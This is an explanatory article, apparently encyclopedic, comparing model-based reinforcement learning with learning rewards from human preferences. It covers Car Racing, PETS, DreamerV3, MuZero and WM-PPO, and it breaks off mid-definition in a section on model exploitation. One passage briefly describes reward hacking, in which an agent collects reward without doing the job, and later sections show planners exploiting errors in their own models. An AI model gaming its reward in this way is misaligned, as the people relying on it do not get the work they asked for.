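# Model-based reinforcement learning compared with learning a reward from human preferences

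## Two things a learning agent may lack: a transition model and a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns how to act by trying things and receiving numerical rewards that grade the results. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a transition model, which predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions, and uses the predictions to plan or to practise. In preference-based reinforcement learning, the agent is not given rewards. Instead, people compare pairs of short behaviours and say which they prefer, and the agent infers a reward from their answers. The two methods supply different things that an agent may lack at the start, and some systems use both.

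### The Markov decision process

In *Car Racing*, a small game in Gymnasium, a car has to learn to drive round a track. Gymnasium is a library of test environments that researchers use to compare learning methods. Researchers usually describe such a task mathematically as a Markov decision process, which has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor.

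A state describes the situation at one moment, fully enough that knowing the earlier history would not improve any prediction. This requirement is called the Markov property, and it can be hard to meet. In Car Racing, the agent sees a 96-by-96-pixel colour image of the car and track from above. A still image does not show speed, so the game displays the car's true speed along the bottom, together with the steering wheel position, a gyroscope reading and four brake sensor readings. Strictly, the image is still not a complete state, because the game gives a reward for each piece of track only on the first visit, and the image does not record everywhere the car has already been.

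An action in the standard version is three numbers: steering between −1 (full left) and +1 (full right), gas between 0 and 1, and braking between 0 and 1. The transition function, T(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. Gymnasium's instructions for human players say that the car has powerful rear-wheel drive and that they should not accelerate and turn at the same time. The car's tendency to spin off when they do both is a fact about transitions and does not depend on whether anyone considers spinning off bad.

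The reward function, R(s, a), assigns a number to each step. The car loses 0.1 on every frame and gains 1000/N whenever it reaches a new tile of track, where N is the number of tiles. A full lap in 732 frames therefore scores 1000 − 73.2 = 926.8. If the car strays far off the track, the reward for that step is −100 and the episode ends. Otherwise the episode ends when the car has visited every tile, or after 1,000 frames.

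A policy is the agent's rule for acting; π(a | s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s. What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ is the one after it, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Summing matters because good driving often lowers the immediate reward. Braking before a bend delays the next tile by a few frames, each of which takes 0.1 off the reward, but it may let the car earn the rewards on the rest of the lap.

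The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ). This number is the effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter to the agent's objective. With γ = 0.99 it is 100 frames, and the first 100 frames carry about 63% of the total weight. A tile 732 frames ahead then has a weight of 0.0006, so at the start of the lap the finish adds almost nothing to the objective. With γ = 0.999 the horizon is 1,000 frames and the same tile has a weight of 0.48. Changing γ therefore changes the objective even when the track and the scoring rule stay the same.

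### What happens and what is wanted

The transitions determine what will happen if the car takes a given action, and the reward defines which of the possible outcomes somebody wants. According to *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025), the environment fixes the states, actions and transitions, while the designer of the task has to craft the reward.

The transitions and the reward can change independently. If a car's tyres wear, its transitions change, but a fast, clean lap is as good as before. Carrying a nervous passenger changes the goal without affecting the physics. A learned transition model or reward can therefore be reused in a new task. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, point out that a robot can learn one transition model and reuse it for many users, each with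 their own reward. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, choose to learn a reward function rather than a policy because a reward function can be reused where the dynamics differ.

An agent may lack a transition model, a reward, or both. A chess program has both from the start, since the rules give the transitions and checkmate gives the reward. In the textbook version of reinforcement learning, the agent starts with neither. *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes an agent that at first knows only which states and actions are possible. A robot arm may have exact equations of motion but no reward that specifies how its owner wants the dishes stacked.

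An agent can also receive rewards without knowing the reward function. The car in the game gets a number for each frame it drives, but not the formula that produces the number, so it cannot calculate what an untried manoeuvre would have scored. To score imagined driving, a model-based agent has to fit a second model, which predicts reward, to the numbers it has received.

In the preference-based setting, the agent lacks even those numbers. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes this setting as a modified Markov decision process. It keeps the states, actions, transitions and discount factor, specifies the distribution of starting states, and replaces the reward with a function ρ, the probability that the expert prefers one trajectory (a run of states and actions) to another. ρ is a probability because experts make mistakes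 and contradict themselves. The agent never sees ρ, only a finite list of answers drawn from it. Many methods then fit a reward to those answers, commonly with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference in total reward between two trajectories into the probability that one is preferred.

### Where an environmental reward comes from

In practice, a person writes the reward function, although diagrams of reinforcement learning show the reward as an arrow from the environment to the agent. In Car Racing, for example, the reward of −0.1 per frame is set in a line of code, and the programmer could have chosen −0.2.

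Such choices can have consequences the author may not have intended. A car that never moves loses 0.1 on each of 1,000 frames, for a total of about −100. A car that shoots off the playfield on its fiftieth frame scores −4.9 for the time and −100 for the exit. If the track has 300 tiles and this car reaches two new ones on the way, it scores slightly higher than the parked car. No car owner would rank the two that way. The rule also has no term for jerky steering, and cutting across the grass carries no penalty by itself.

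The author's rule may be a formula, such as the one Yu and colleagues describe for the standard simulated walker. Their formula rewards the walker for staying up and moving forward and penalizes it for the effort of its movements. The rule may also be a threshold on a sensor, as in the classic exercise of balancing a pole on a cart, where the reward is −1 when the pole tips past a set angle. For an agent that writes software, it may be a program that runs the code and checks whether it passes the tests.

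Reddy and colleagues consider the reward rule easy to write for Go and StarCraft, and hard to write for driving cars and controlling robot arms. Wirth and colleagues list four sources of trouble. The first is reward hacking, where the agent collects the reward without doing the job. The second is that the reward usually has to guide the learner as well as define the goal. If Car Racing gave 1,000 points at the finish line and nothing before it, the reward would express the aim but give a beginner no sign of progress for hundreds of frames. The third is events that should never happen. In a cancer treatment problem, the patient's death ought to count as infinitely bad, but the standard algorithms break on infinite rewards, so somebody has to pick a finite number. The fourth is the trade-off between several aims when nobody knows how much weight each should get. Some designers leave that trade-off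 open on purpose. For the MetaDrive driving simulator, *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* defines a cost function separate from the reward, and whoever trains the agent must decide how to weigh the two.

A person is behind the reward in both settings, so it is slightly misleading to contrast a reward "from the environment" with one "from people". The settings differ in when the person judges and what they look at. For an environmental reward, someone writes a rule in advance, for situations they have to imagine, and the computer then applies it to every step with very little computation. A person who answers queries compares pairs of specific behaviours after seeing them, and an algorithm has to generalise from those answers to everything else. Yu and colleagues describe a newer arrangement that blurs the contrast further, in which a large language model writes the reward function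 or answers the comparisons in place of a person.

### Two questions, four combinations

Whether an agent learns a transition model is a separate question from whether its reward comes from the environment or from people. The two are easy to confuse when comparing model-based with preference-based learning.

An agent that learns no transition model is model-free. It improves its policy directly from what happened to it. Q-learning is the standard example. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect after taking action a in state s. Each time it acts, receives reward r and lands in state s′, it corrects the estimate:

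Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one. The better-informed estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, and α sets how far the old estimate moves toward it. In the version of Car Racing with five separate actions (steer left, steer right, gas, brake, do nothing), the agent would come to rate "brake" highly before a bend because braking there had led to high total rewards. This procedure includes no prediction that braking lowers the speed. A model-based agent learns to make that prediction and can use it to estimate the effect of braking without actually braking.

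| Combination | Named method | How the car would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free, environmental reward | Q-learning | It drives, receives the score and corrects its estimate of how good each action is. |
| Model-based, environmental reward | Dyna | It drives and receives the score, fits a transition model to the drives, and learns from predicted steps as well as real ones. |
| Model-free, preferences | PEBBLE | It drives, a person compares clips of the driving, and it learns to maximise a reward fitted to the answers. |
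| Model-based, preferences | MoP-RL | It fits a transition model, a person compares clips of predicted driving, and it plans with the transition model and the fitted reward together. |

Dyna and PEBBLE differ in both whether they use a transition model and where the reward comes from. If one needs fewer laps in an experiment, we can't tell which difference is responsible. To measure the effect of a transition model, we have to keep the reward source fixed, for instance by comparing MoP-RL with PEBBLE. Liu and colleagues, who built MoP-RL, treat PEBBLE as the state of the art in simulated walking and object handling, and model-free methods like it as the standard to improve on.

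Combining a transition model with preferences is the most recent of the four combinations. According to Liu and colleagues, earlier work on preferences mostly either used no transition model or assumed perfect knowledge of the dynamics. The most similar method is ReQueST, by Reddy and colleagues, who tested it on an earlier version of the same car racing game. It learns the transitions and shows people imagined driving, but has them grade every step rather than compare two clips.

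### Two meanings of "model"

In research on planning and control, "model" means a predictor of transitions, but in work on human feedback, especially with language models, "the model" is often a reward model, a function that scores behaviour. Yu and colleagues use "reward model" more broadly, for any reward function, including a handwritten one. A "model-free" method can therefore train a "reward model", as PEBBLE does.

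Some older definitions count both the transitions and the reward function as the model of the environment. On a strict reading of these definitions, PEBBLE would not be model-free, because it estimates a reward function. In their survey, Wirth and colleagues mostly use "model-based" to mean that the designer knows the dynamics in advance, whereas in current work it usually means that the agent learns them. They also call the function fitted to preferences a utility function. The terms "transition model" and "learned reward" are the least open to misreading.

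### What learning costs

Four costs matter in comparing these methods, and a method that is cheap in one can be ruinous in another.

*Real interactions* are steps the agent takes in the actual environment. Model-free methods tend to need a great many of them, which use electricity in a simulator and take hours of track time on a physical car.

*Unsafe interactions* should be counted separately, because an average hides them. In a game, a learner may leave the playfield thousands of times, receiving −100 each time, without doing any harm, but with a real vehicle even one such mistake may be unacceptable. An agent that can first try a manoeuvre in its transition model may avoid the accident, provided that the model predicts the manoeuvre's outcome correctly.

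Preference-based methods require people's time. Wirth and colleagues observe that a person's answer is usually harder to obtain than another stretch of autonomous driving, and that many algorithms ignore the difference. Experiments tend to report the number of answers, which is only a rough guide to time. Under ReQueST's scheme of grading each step, a 50-step clip takes 50 judgements, while comparing two such clips takes one, though that one answer carries less information. Reddy and colleagues used simulated users, so no person spent time giving answers.

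*Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows how much a shortage of human preference labels hurts performance. With 50 labels, ordinary preference learning recovered 38% of the performance of a policy trained on the true reward in one simulated walking task, and 21% in another. Also training the reward network's internal representation to capture how states follow one another raised these figures to 83% and 66%. Knowledge of the transitions replaced some of the human labour in these tasks, although it was used to improve the learned reward rather than to provide a simulator for planning.

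Environmental rewards also take human time. Someone has to write the scoring rule, watch how the agent behaves under it, and fix its flaws, work that Yu and colleagues call resource-intensive. A comparison that counts human time only after the rule is finished therefore understates how much an environmental reward requires.

Planning can take a lot of *computation*. If the car's planner considers 500 sequences of actions, each 30 steps long, and refines them over five rounds, it calls the transition model 75,000 times to choose a single action. It then repeats the process on the next frame. Model-free Q-learning chooses by looking up or computing one estimate for each of the five actions.

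## How model-based reinforcement learning uses the environment's reward

A model-based agent alternates between acting in the real environment and using what it has learned to improve its behaviour. For the car in Car Racing, one round of this loop has five steps:

1. The car drives with its current policy, which is random at first, and the program stores the state s, action a, reward r and next state s′ of every frame.
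2. The program fits the transition model to the stored frames, so that the model predicts s′ from s and a.
3. The program fits a reward predictor to the same frames, so that it can also score imagined ones.
4. The agent either plans, by comparing imagined drives and choosing the one with the highest predicted score, or trains its policy on imagined drives as if they were real.
5. The car drives again with the improved behaviour, and the new frames join the old ones.

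Very little of the stored data concerns the reward. If each frame is a 96-by-96 colour image, the transition model has to predict 27,648 values per frame, while the reward predictor has to predict only one. Designs differ mainly in how they use the reward.

### A planner that has the reward formula

The simplest design skips the reward predictor. PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), which Chua, Calandra and colleagues introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018), stores states, actions and next states, but no rewards. It trains five neural networks, each on a different random resample of the data. Each network outputs a mean μ and a covariance C for the next state, so it expresses how uncertain the prediction is. The loss for one network is

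loss = Σₙ [μ(sₙ, aₙ) − sₙ₊₁]ᵀ C(sₙ, aₙ)⁻¹ [μ(sₙ, aₙ) − sₙ₊₁] + log det C(sₙ, aₙ)

The loss has two parts, neither of which includes the reward. The first penalises errors, more heavily when the network was confident. The second stops the network from predicting high uncertainty for everything.

It enters when PETS plans. The planner proposes sequences of actions and runs each one through the networks from 20 copies of the current state, which drift apart because the predictions are random. The score of a sequence is the total reward along the way, averaged over the copies:

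score = Σ_τ (1/20) Σₚ r(s_τᵖ, a_τ)

The planner then samples new sequences close to the ones that scored well, and repeats this several times. It executes only the first action of the best sequence, then plans again from the resulting state. This procedure is called model predictive control.

PETS evaluates r on states that have never occurred, so someone has to give it the formula for r. This is easy if, for example, the reward is forward speed and the state includes that speed. It would be awkward in Car Racing, where the image does not show which tiles have already given a reward.

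On half-cheetah, a simulated running task, PETS needed about 8 times fewer steps than Soft Actor-Critic and 125 times fewer than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), both model-free methods. However, these methods learn only from the rewards for steps they take, while PETS can use the reward formula to score any state its model predicts. The comparison therefore measures the combined benefit of a transition model and a known reward formula.

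### An agent that learns to predict its rewards

When the agent receives rewards but not the formula, it has to learn the reward as well. DreamerV3, described by its developers Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, does this with a world model that works on compressed states. An encoder turns each image x into a short code z, and a recurrent network keeps a memory h of what came before. From h alone, the model guesses the next code before it sees the image. From h and z together, it reconstructs the image and predicts the reward r and a flag c for whether the episode continues. The loss at each step is

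L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep

L_pred = −ln p(x | h, z) − ln p(r | h, z) − ln p(c | h, z)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[ sg(q(z | h, x)) ‖ p(z | h) ])

L_rep = max(1, KL[ q(z | h, x) ‖ sg(p(z | h)) ])

Here q is the encoder's distribution over codes, p(z | h) is the prediction made without the image, and KL measures how far apart the two are. sg blocks learning through whatever it encloses, so L_dyn moves the prediction towards the code, while L_rep makes the code easier to predict. Neither term has any effect while the KL is below 1. The reward appears only in the term −ln p(r | h, z).

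DreamerV3 then learns to act inside this model. Starting from stored states, it generates imagined rollouts with a horizon of 16 steps. A network called the critic estimates the return from each state, and another called the actor, which is the policy, chooses the actions. The critic's training target combines predicted rewards r with the critic's own estimates v:

Rₜ = rₜ + γ cₜ [ (1 − λ) vₜ + λ Rₜ₊₁ ], with R_T = v_T at the end of the rollout

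The number λ sets how much the target draws on rewards further along the rollout and how much on the critic's estimates. The actor then minimises

L_actor = −Σₜ [ Aₜ ln π(aₜ | sₜ) + η H(π) ], where Aₜ = (Rₜ − vₜ) / max(1, S)

Aₜ is the advantage, or how much better the action turned out than the critic predicted. S is the typical spread of returns, and H is the randomness of the policy. The small bonus η keeps that randomness from disappearing too early.

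DreamerV3 uses γ = 0.997, so its effective horizon is about 333 steps. The steps inside one rollout carry less than 5% of the total weight, and the critic estimates the value of everything later. If the reward predictor misses a reward, the error therefore spreads to the critic's estimates and then to the actor. DreamerV3 limits this by also training the critic on real stored rewards, with a weight of 0.3, but it never trains the actor on real steps.

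DreamerV3 did well on more than 150 tasks with one fixed configuration. The best-known task is collecting a diamond in the video game Minecraft. The agent must find 12 items in sequence and gets a reward only when it finds each one. Every agent that Hafner and colleagues trained found diamonds within 100 million steps, without human demonstrations.

Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap presented in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), goes further in separating learning about transitions from learning about reward. It first trains a world model on recorded Minecraft play, then adds a policy and a reward predictor and improves the policy in imagination. It obtained diamonds without practising in the game itself. The policy still learns to maximize reward, but only after most of the learning about transitions is complete.

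### A model trained only on rewards, values and moves

MuZero takes the opposite approach. Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced it in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). It turns the current observation into a hidden state, and predicts how that hidden state will change over a series of actions. It never reconstructs an image or a board. At each imagined step k it predicts only a reward rᵏ, a value vᵏ and a set of move probabilities pᵏ, and its loss is

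L = Σₖ [ ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²

The targets are the observed reward u, a return z computed from real play, and the move probabilities π that a tree search produced when the agent chose its move. The last term keeps the network's weights small.

In this design, the reward affects what the transition model learns. The hidden state has to keep whatever helps predict reward, value and moves, and can drop everything else. If every reward were zero, a hidden state that never changed would be enough to predict rewards and values perfectly, so training would not lead the model to learn how the game works.

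Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on 14 tasks while preventing either the reward and value predictions or the image reconstruction from shaping the model's internal states. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction. DreamerV3 thus learns its model of the environment largely without the reward, and uses the reward mainly to choose actions.

### Why rare rewards are hard to predict

A reward predictor works well when rewards are frequent and change smoothly, but it often fails when they are sparse, meaning that nearly all steps give no reward. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) plotted DreamerV3's predicted rewards against the true ones on four sparse-reward tasks and found that the predictions missed many of the large rewards entirely.

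They suspected the squared-error loss that reward predictors commonly use. Suppose an episode has a single reward of 1, at step 50. A predictor that places the reward at step 49 is wrong by 1 at both steps, so its total squared error is 2. Predicting no reward at all gives an error of only 1. Being one step early therefore produces twice the error of missing the reward completely, though the early prediction is far more useful for planning.

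DreamSmooth changes the training data to remove this penalty. Before storing an episode, it spreads each reward over neighbouring steps while keeping the total the same. One version spreads it evenly over nine steps, so each gets 1/9. A predictor that is one step early is now wrong only at the two ends:

| Prediction | Squared error, single reward of 1 | Squared error, reward spread over nine steps |
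|---|---|---|
| Correct timing | 0 | 0 |
| One step early | 2 | 2/81 ≈ 0.02 |
| No reward at all | 1 | 9/81 ≈ 0.11 |

The arithmetic does not fully explain the failure, because a predictor can also spread its prediction over several steps. If a reward of 1 is equally likely to fall on any of five steps, predicting 0.2 on each gives a squared error of 0.64 on the step with the reward and 0.04 on each of the other four. The total error is 0.80, compared with 1 for predicting no reward, and the predictions still add up to the full reward. An ideal predictor trained on squared error would therefore spread out a rare reward rather than omit it. DreamerV3 also uses a different loss, which compares probabilities over a range of possible rewards.

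Other causes must contribute. One is that the rewarded moment can look almost the same as the moments around it. In one task, a wheel loader earns a reward for dumping rocks into a truck, and the camera does not clearly show when they land. Another is the small number of rewarded examples. When Lee and colleagues trained the predictor more often on sequences with sparse rewards, performance improved, but learning was still slower than with DreamSmooth. Making the reward network larger had almost no effect.

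The missing predictions affected behaviour. In RoboDesk, where a robot arm must complete several tasks in order, the predictor did not reliably detect the completion of the second task, and the agent got stuck after the first. With smoothing, DreamerV3 learned faster and reached higher scores on RoboDesk, on turning a block with a robot hand, and on the wheel loader task. This evidence is modest, as the learning curves come from three runs per method. Smoothing made little difference on standard control tasks and Atari games, where rewards were already easy to predict.

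In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game with 22 achievements, smoothing improved reward prediction for 15 of the 19 achievements that any agent reached. Yet the two versions that spread rewards both forwards and backwards in time scored worse than plain DreamerV3. Lee and colleagues attribute the lower scores to false alarms. When some of the reward moves to steps before the achievement, the predictor has to anticipate the achievement, and it begins to predict rewards that never come. In a follow-up test, spreading rewards only to later steps worked best, and spreading them only to earlier steps worked worst. Lee and colleagues also prove that spreading rewards only to later steps leaves the best policy unchanged, provided that the state includes the history.

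### When the agent never finds the reward

Smoothing helps only after the agent has come across a reward. Until then, the reward predictor has only zeros to learn from, and imagined practice can't guide the policy towards a reward. The transition model can make this worse. Suppose the car once spun off on the inside line of a bend, and its model now predicts that this always happens. The policy avoids the inside line, so the car collects no data that could correct the model. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) connects this to a known result in control theory. A learner that always acts on its best-fitting model may end up with a model that is accurate only for the actions it takes.

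Their remedy is to make the transition model slightly optimistic. They add this term to DreamerV3's loss:

L_opt = −α Σ A ln p(z′ | h′) − η Σ H(p)

This term has the same form as the actor's loss, with the probability of a transition in place of the probability of an action. Imagined transitions that led to better returns than expected become slightly more probable in the model. The agent then tries them, and training on the real data corrects the model where it was too optimistic. The weight α has to be tiny. Mete and colleagues use 0.0001, and at 0.1 performance collapsed on a balancing task with sparse rewards.

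In the main result, the mean score on 26 Atari games rose from 97% to 153%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. Two games, Krull and Up N Down, account for about 54 of the 55 points gained. Up N Down has frequent rewards, so its gain is little evidence of how the method handles sparse ones. On Krull, the median score fell from 8,955 to 7,215, so a few very high runs must have raised the mean.

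The control tasks are better evidence. On a sparse version of Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-link pendulum, the median score rose from 1.5 to 28 with joint positions as input and from 0 to 36 with images. These gains are clear, but the scores are still low on a scale that runs to 1,000. In Private Eye, an Atari game known for its rare rewards, the mean nearly doubled while the median stayed at 100, compared with a human score of 69,571. Optimism seems to help some runs find rewards that plain DreamerV3 misses, but not reliably.

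### One reward at the end, for language agents

Agents built on language models often face an extreme version of the problem, because their only reward is a 1 or 0 at the end of a task. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add a world model to PPO for this setting and call the result WM-PPO. They tested it in two text-based environments, ALFWorld (household tasks such as cleaning a plate and putting it away) and ScienceWorld (elementary science experiments).

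WM-PPO has no separate reward predictor. Its world model is a language model that learns to predict the next observation o′ as text, from the history x and the action a:

L_WM = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(o′ᵢ | x, a, o′₍<ᵢ₎)

The sum runs over the N tokens (pieces of text) in the observation. Failed attempts are as useful for this as successful ones, since they also show what actions do. The reward enters through PPO's critic V, which learns from real outcomes to estimate the probability of success from each state.

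At each step the policy samples four actions and carries out the first. The world model predicts what each would lead to, and the critic values the predicted results. These values affect learning in two ways. The policy shifts towards the action with the best predicted result: if one of the four samples contains that action, it gets an advantage of +3/4 and each of the others −1/4, before scaling. The critic, meanwhile, gets an extra target, q̄, the average value of the four predicted results:

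L_V = Σ (V(s) − G(s))² + 0.5 Σ w (V(s) − q̄)²

Here G(s) is the average real outcome of attempts that passed through state s. The weight w, which also scales the policy's extra advantages, depends on real tests. For each training task, the agent returns to three randomly chosen points, tries a different action and continues to the end. If the critic's preferences have recently failed to match the outcomes of these tests, w falls to zero.

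With a similar number of real steps, WM-PPO raised success from 63.5% under PPO to 87.5% on ALFWorld, and from 39.3% to 52.9% on ScienceWorld. Several refinements of PPO without a world model did about as well on ALFWorld, where scores were close to the ceiling. On ScienceWorld, the best of them reached 46.5% in a single run. The extra attempts do not explain the gain, since a version that kept them but dropped the comparisons of predicted results reached 40.8% on ScienceWorld, while an otherwise identical version that used the comparisons to train the policy reached 47.2%. WM-PPO needed fewer real steps but used 2.7 to 3.8 times as many GPU-hours as PPO.

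In one preliminary experiment, Gao and colleagues updated a partly trained ALFWorld policy using only preferences generated by the world model and critic, without any task reward. Success rose from 57.1% to 65.3%. However, the critic had already learned from earlier rewards, so the preferences still came from the reward.

### Whether the method needs the environment's reward

A model-based agent can learn its transition model without the environment's reward. PETS, for example, fits its networks without storing any rewards, and an agent can also explore without them.

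In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed giving an agent a reward equal to the prediction error of its world model, ‖predicted s′ − actual s′‖, so that it goes where its predictions are bad. But noise is impossible to predict, so the agent may watch a television showing static forever. Schmidhuber's second proposal rewards the agent for the drop in error after one training update, which is small on average for pure noise.

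Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, start from the world model's total improvement on everything the agent has seen. They show that, when later improvements count as much as early ones, this total reduces to a reward at each step equal to the model's current error minus the error that will remain after training. A second network learns to estimate the remaining error, which is high for random noise and near zero for anything the model can learn to predict. In a small grid world with both predictable and random parts, this reward produced a more accurate world model, with less training, than rewarding raw error or visits to unfamiliar places. The grid world was deliberately simple, and the result may not carry over to images.

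*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar et al., 2020) introduced Plan2Explore, an agent for image-based control. The agent trains several predictors and seeks out states where their predictions differ. It receives a task's reward only after exploring, then trains a policy on experience simulated by its learned world model. It performed nearly as well as an agent that had the reward from the start.

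*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin and colleagues, 2020) gives a theoretical guarantee for this two-stage approach. In an environment with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, a number of exploratory episodes proportional to S²A, times factors that depend on H and the desired accuracy, is enough to find a nearly optimal policy for each of any number of rewards revealed later. For one known reward, the best methods need a number proportional to SA. The extra factor of S arises because the agent explores without knowing which parts of the environment will matter. The guarantee covers environments small enough to list every state, which excludes Car Racing when the agent observes it as images.

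A model-based agent still needs a reward to choose how to behave. Every policy is optimal under some reward, such as one that is 1 when the agent does what the policy would do and 0 otherwise. Data about transitions alone therefore cannot show that a policy is bad. Curiosity bonuses do not remove the need for a reward, because they are themselves rewards for gathering information.

Model-based reinforcement learning needs some reward by the time it plans or trains a policy. The planner in PETS would work the same way if the function r came from people's judgements instead of a programmer's formula.

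### Using one transition model for many tasks

The work needed to reuse a transition model for a new task depends on the design. PETS needs only a new reward function, while DreamerV3 has to fit a new reward predictor and then retrain the actor and critic in imagination. This requires no new driving if the new reward can be computed from old recordings. For example, a penalty for jerky steering can be computed this way because the recordings already contain every steering action.

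MuZero's model is harder to reuse for a new task because it may have discarded details that did not affect the old reward but matter for the new one, such as the colour of a kerb. The optimistic version of DreamerV3 has a milder form of this problem because the old reward has slightly distorted its learned transitions.

The reward influences which data the agent collects, even when it is absent from the model's loss. A car trained to finish laps quickly spends most of its time on the track at racing speed. Its model's training data therefore includes little driving on grass, and the model's predictions may be badly wrong if the next task is to take the shortest route across the infield. These errors compound when the model predicts many steps ahead.

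WM-PPO shows how quickly a model can go out of date even when the task stays the same. Gao and colleagues froze the world model early in training on ScienceWorld but kept training the policy. Late in training, they examined comparisons where the critic had the clearest preference and the two actions led to different real outcomes. The preferred action was the successful one in 53–64% of cases with the frozen model, against 88–93% when the model kept learning. A transition model meant for many tasks therefore needs data on much more than the behaviour any one task rewards, either from deliberate exploration beforehand or from new driving when the task changes.

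## Errors in the transition model and how planning exploits them

An agent fits its transition model to a limited number of real steps, so the model is always wrong somewhere. Planning magnifies these errors. Each prediction in an imagined rollout builds on the one before, so small errors grow. The planner also chooses the rollout with the highest predicted score, and some rollouts score highly only because the model is wrong about them.

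### How errors grow over a rollout

To imagine 50 frames of driving, the model predicts the first frame from a real one, the second from its own prediction of the first, and so on. If each prediction places the car 2 centimetres too far left, the car is a metre off after 50 frames. The error often grows faster, because the imagined car soon reaches positions and speeds that never occurred in the training data, and the model's predictions are worse there. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), small mistakes in shape, speed or the timing of a contact can build up until the imagined motion is physically impossible.

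A model that is accurate over a few steps can still be poor over many. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four world models on simple simulated tasks. One of them, MoSim, computes each state only from the previous one. Its error was fairly low at first but grew exponentially with the length of the rollout. The other three models' errors grew less, possibly because they gradually lose information about the starting point and fall back on general knowledge of how things move. If so, their long rollouts may look plausible but be of little use for comparing actions. On a task with a spinning object, the error fell over time, probably because the object comes to rest and is then easy to predict.

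When the model predicts probabilities, this drift has a limit. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, over all states and actions. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that after t steps the predicted and true distributions overlap by at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. With δ = 0.01, the guaranteed overlap is 90% after 10 steps, 37% after 100, and 0.06% after the 732 frames of a full lap in Car Racing.

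### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, turns errors in the model into errors in the predicted return. Take any policy and let V be its true expected return and V̂ its expected return in the model. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the reward predictor is never off by more than ε_R, and that the transition error is at most δ. Then

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γδ / (1 − γ)²

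The first term multiplies the reward error by the effective horizon, because the agent can make that error once at every step. The second term grows with the square of the effective horizon, because a wrong transition can occur at every step and affect all the rewards that follow it.

With γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100. A reward error of 0.01 adds at most 1 to the difference, while a transition error of 0.01 adds up to 99. With γ = 0.999, the same transition error gives a bound of 9,990, which is uninformative because no return can exceed 1,000.

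Lobel and Parr trace the excess to the usual proof, which lets a fresh 1% of the probability go wrong at every step. After 100 steps, that adds up to more than all the probability there is. They track the remaining overlap instead and get

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − δ))

With a perfect reward predictor and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 50 for γ = 0.99 and 909 for γ = 0.999. Lobel and Parr prove that no smaller bound is possible without further assumptions. They construct a case where the agent earns 1 at every step forever, but the model predicts a small chance at each step of falling into a state with no reward and no way out. The model's error then has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1 − δ).

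These bounds limit the difference between a policy's value in the model and its value in the real environment. The possible loss doubles when an agent uses the model to choose between policies. If the bound is B, the model may underestimate the best policy's value by B and overestimate a worse policy's value by B, so the planner can choose a policy that is up to 2B worse than the best one.

### Why the planner finds the errors

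A model with a low average error can still produce a bad plan, because the planner picks the sequence of actions with the highest predicted score, which favors sequences the model overestimates. Suppose it compares 500 sequences that would all score the same in reality, and the model's errors on them are random and independent, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest predicted score will be about 3 points too high. In a real model, similar sequences have similar errors, which reduces this effect. But planners such as PETS then sample more sequences near the highest-scoring ones, which moves the search further into the region where the model overestimates the score.

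*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) illustrates the problem with a maze. One imagined route reaches the goal in 7 steps. Another takes 3, because the model lets the agent pass through a wall. A planner that prefers short routes will choose the second. A model can be right about most of the maze and still cause this failure, because one error in the right place can create a false shortcut. In the paper's experiments, models trained on 500 recorded transitions correctly predicted about 88% of the transitions in a 10-by-10 maze.

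This failure, in which a policy scores well under the transition model because the model is wrong but does badly in reality, is called model exploitation. How long it lasts depends on whether the agent can test its plans. An agent that keeps acting in the real maze will walk into the wall, store the result and correct its model. Errors that make an action look too good therefore tend to disappear, unlike errors that keep an agent from trying a good action. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings and can't test the false shortcut, so the error may remain until someone deploys the policy.

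### A definition based on rankings

The simulation lemma measures how far predicted returns are from true ones, but a planner only needs to rank policies correctly. If a model undervalues every policy by half, the planner still picks the best one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) therefore defines exploitation through rankings. Let J_T(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true transitions T, and J_T′(π) its return under the learned model T′. The pair of models is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

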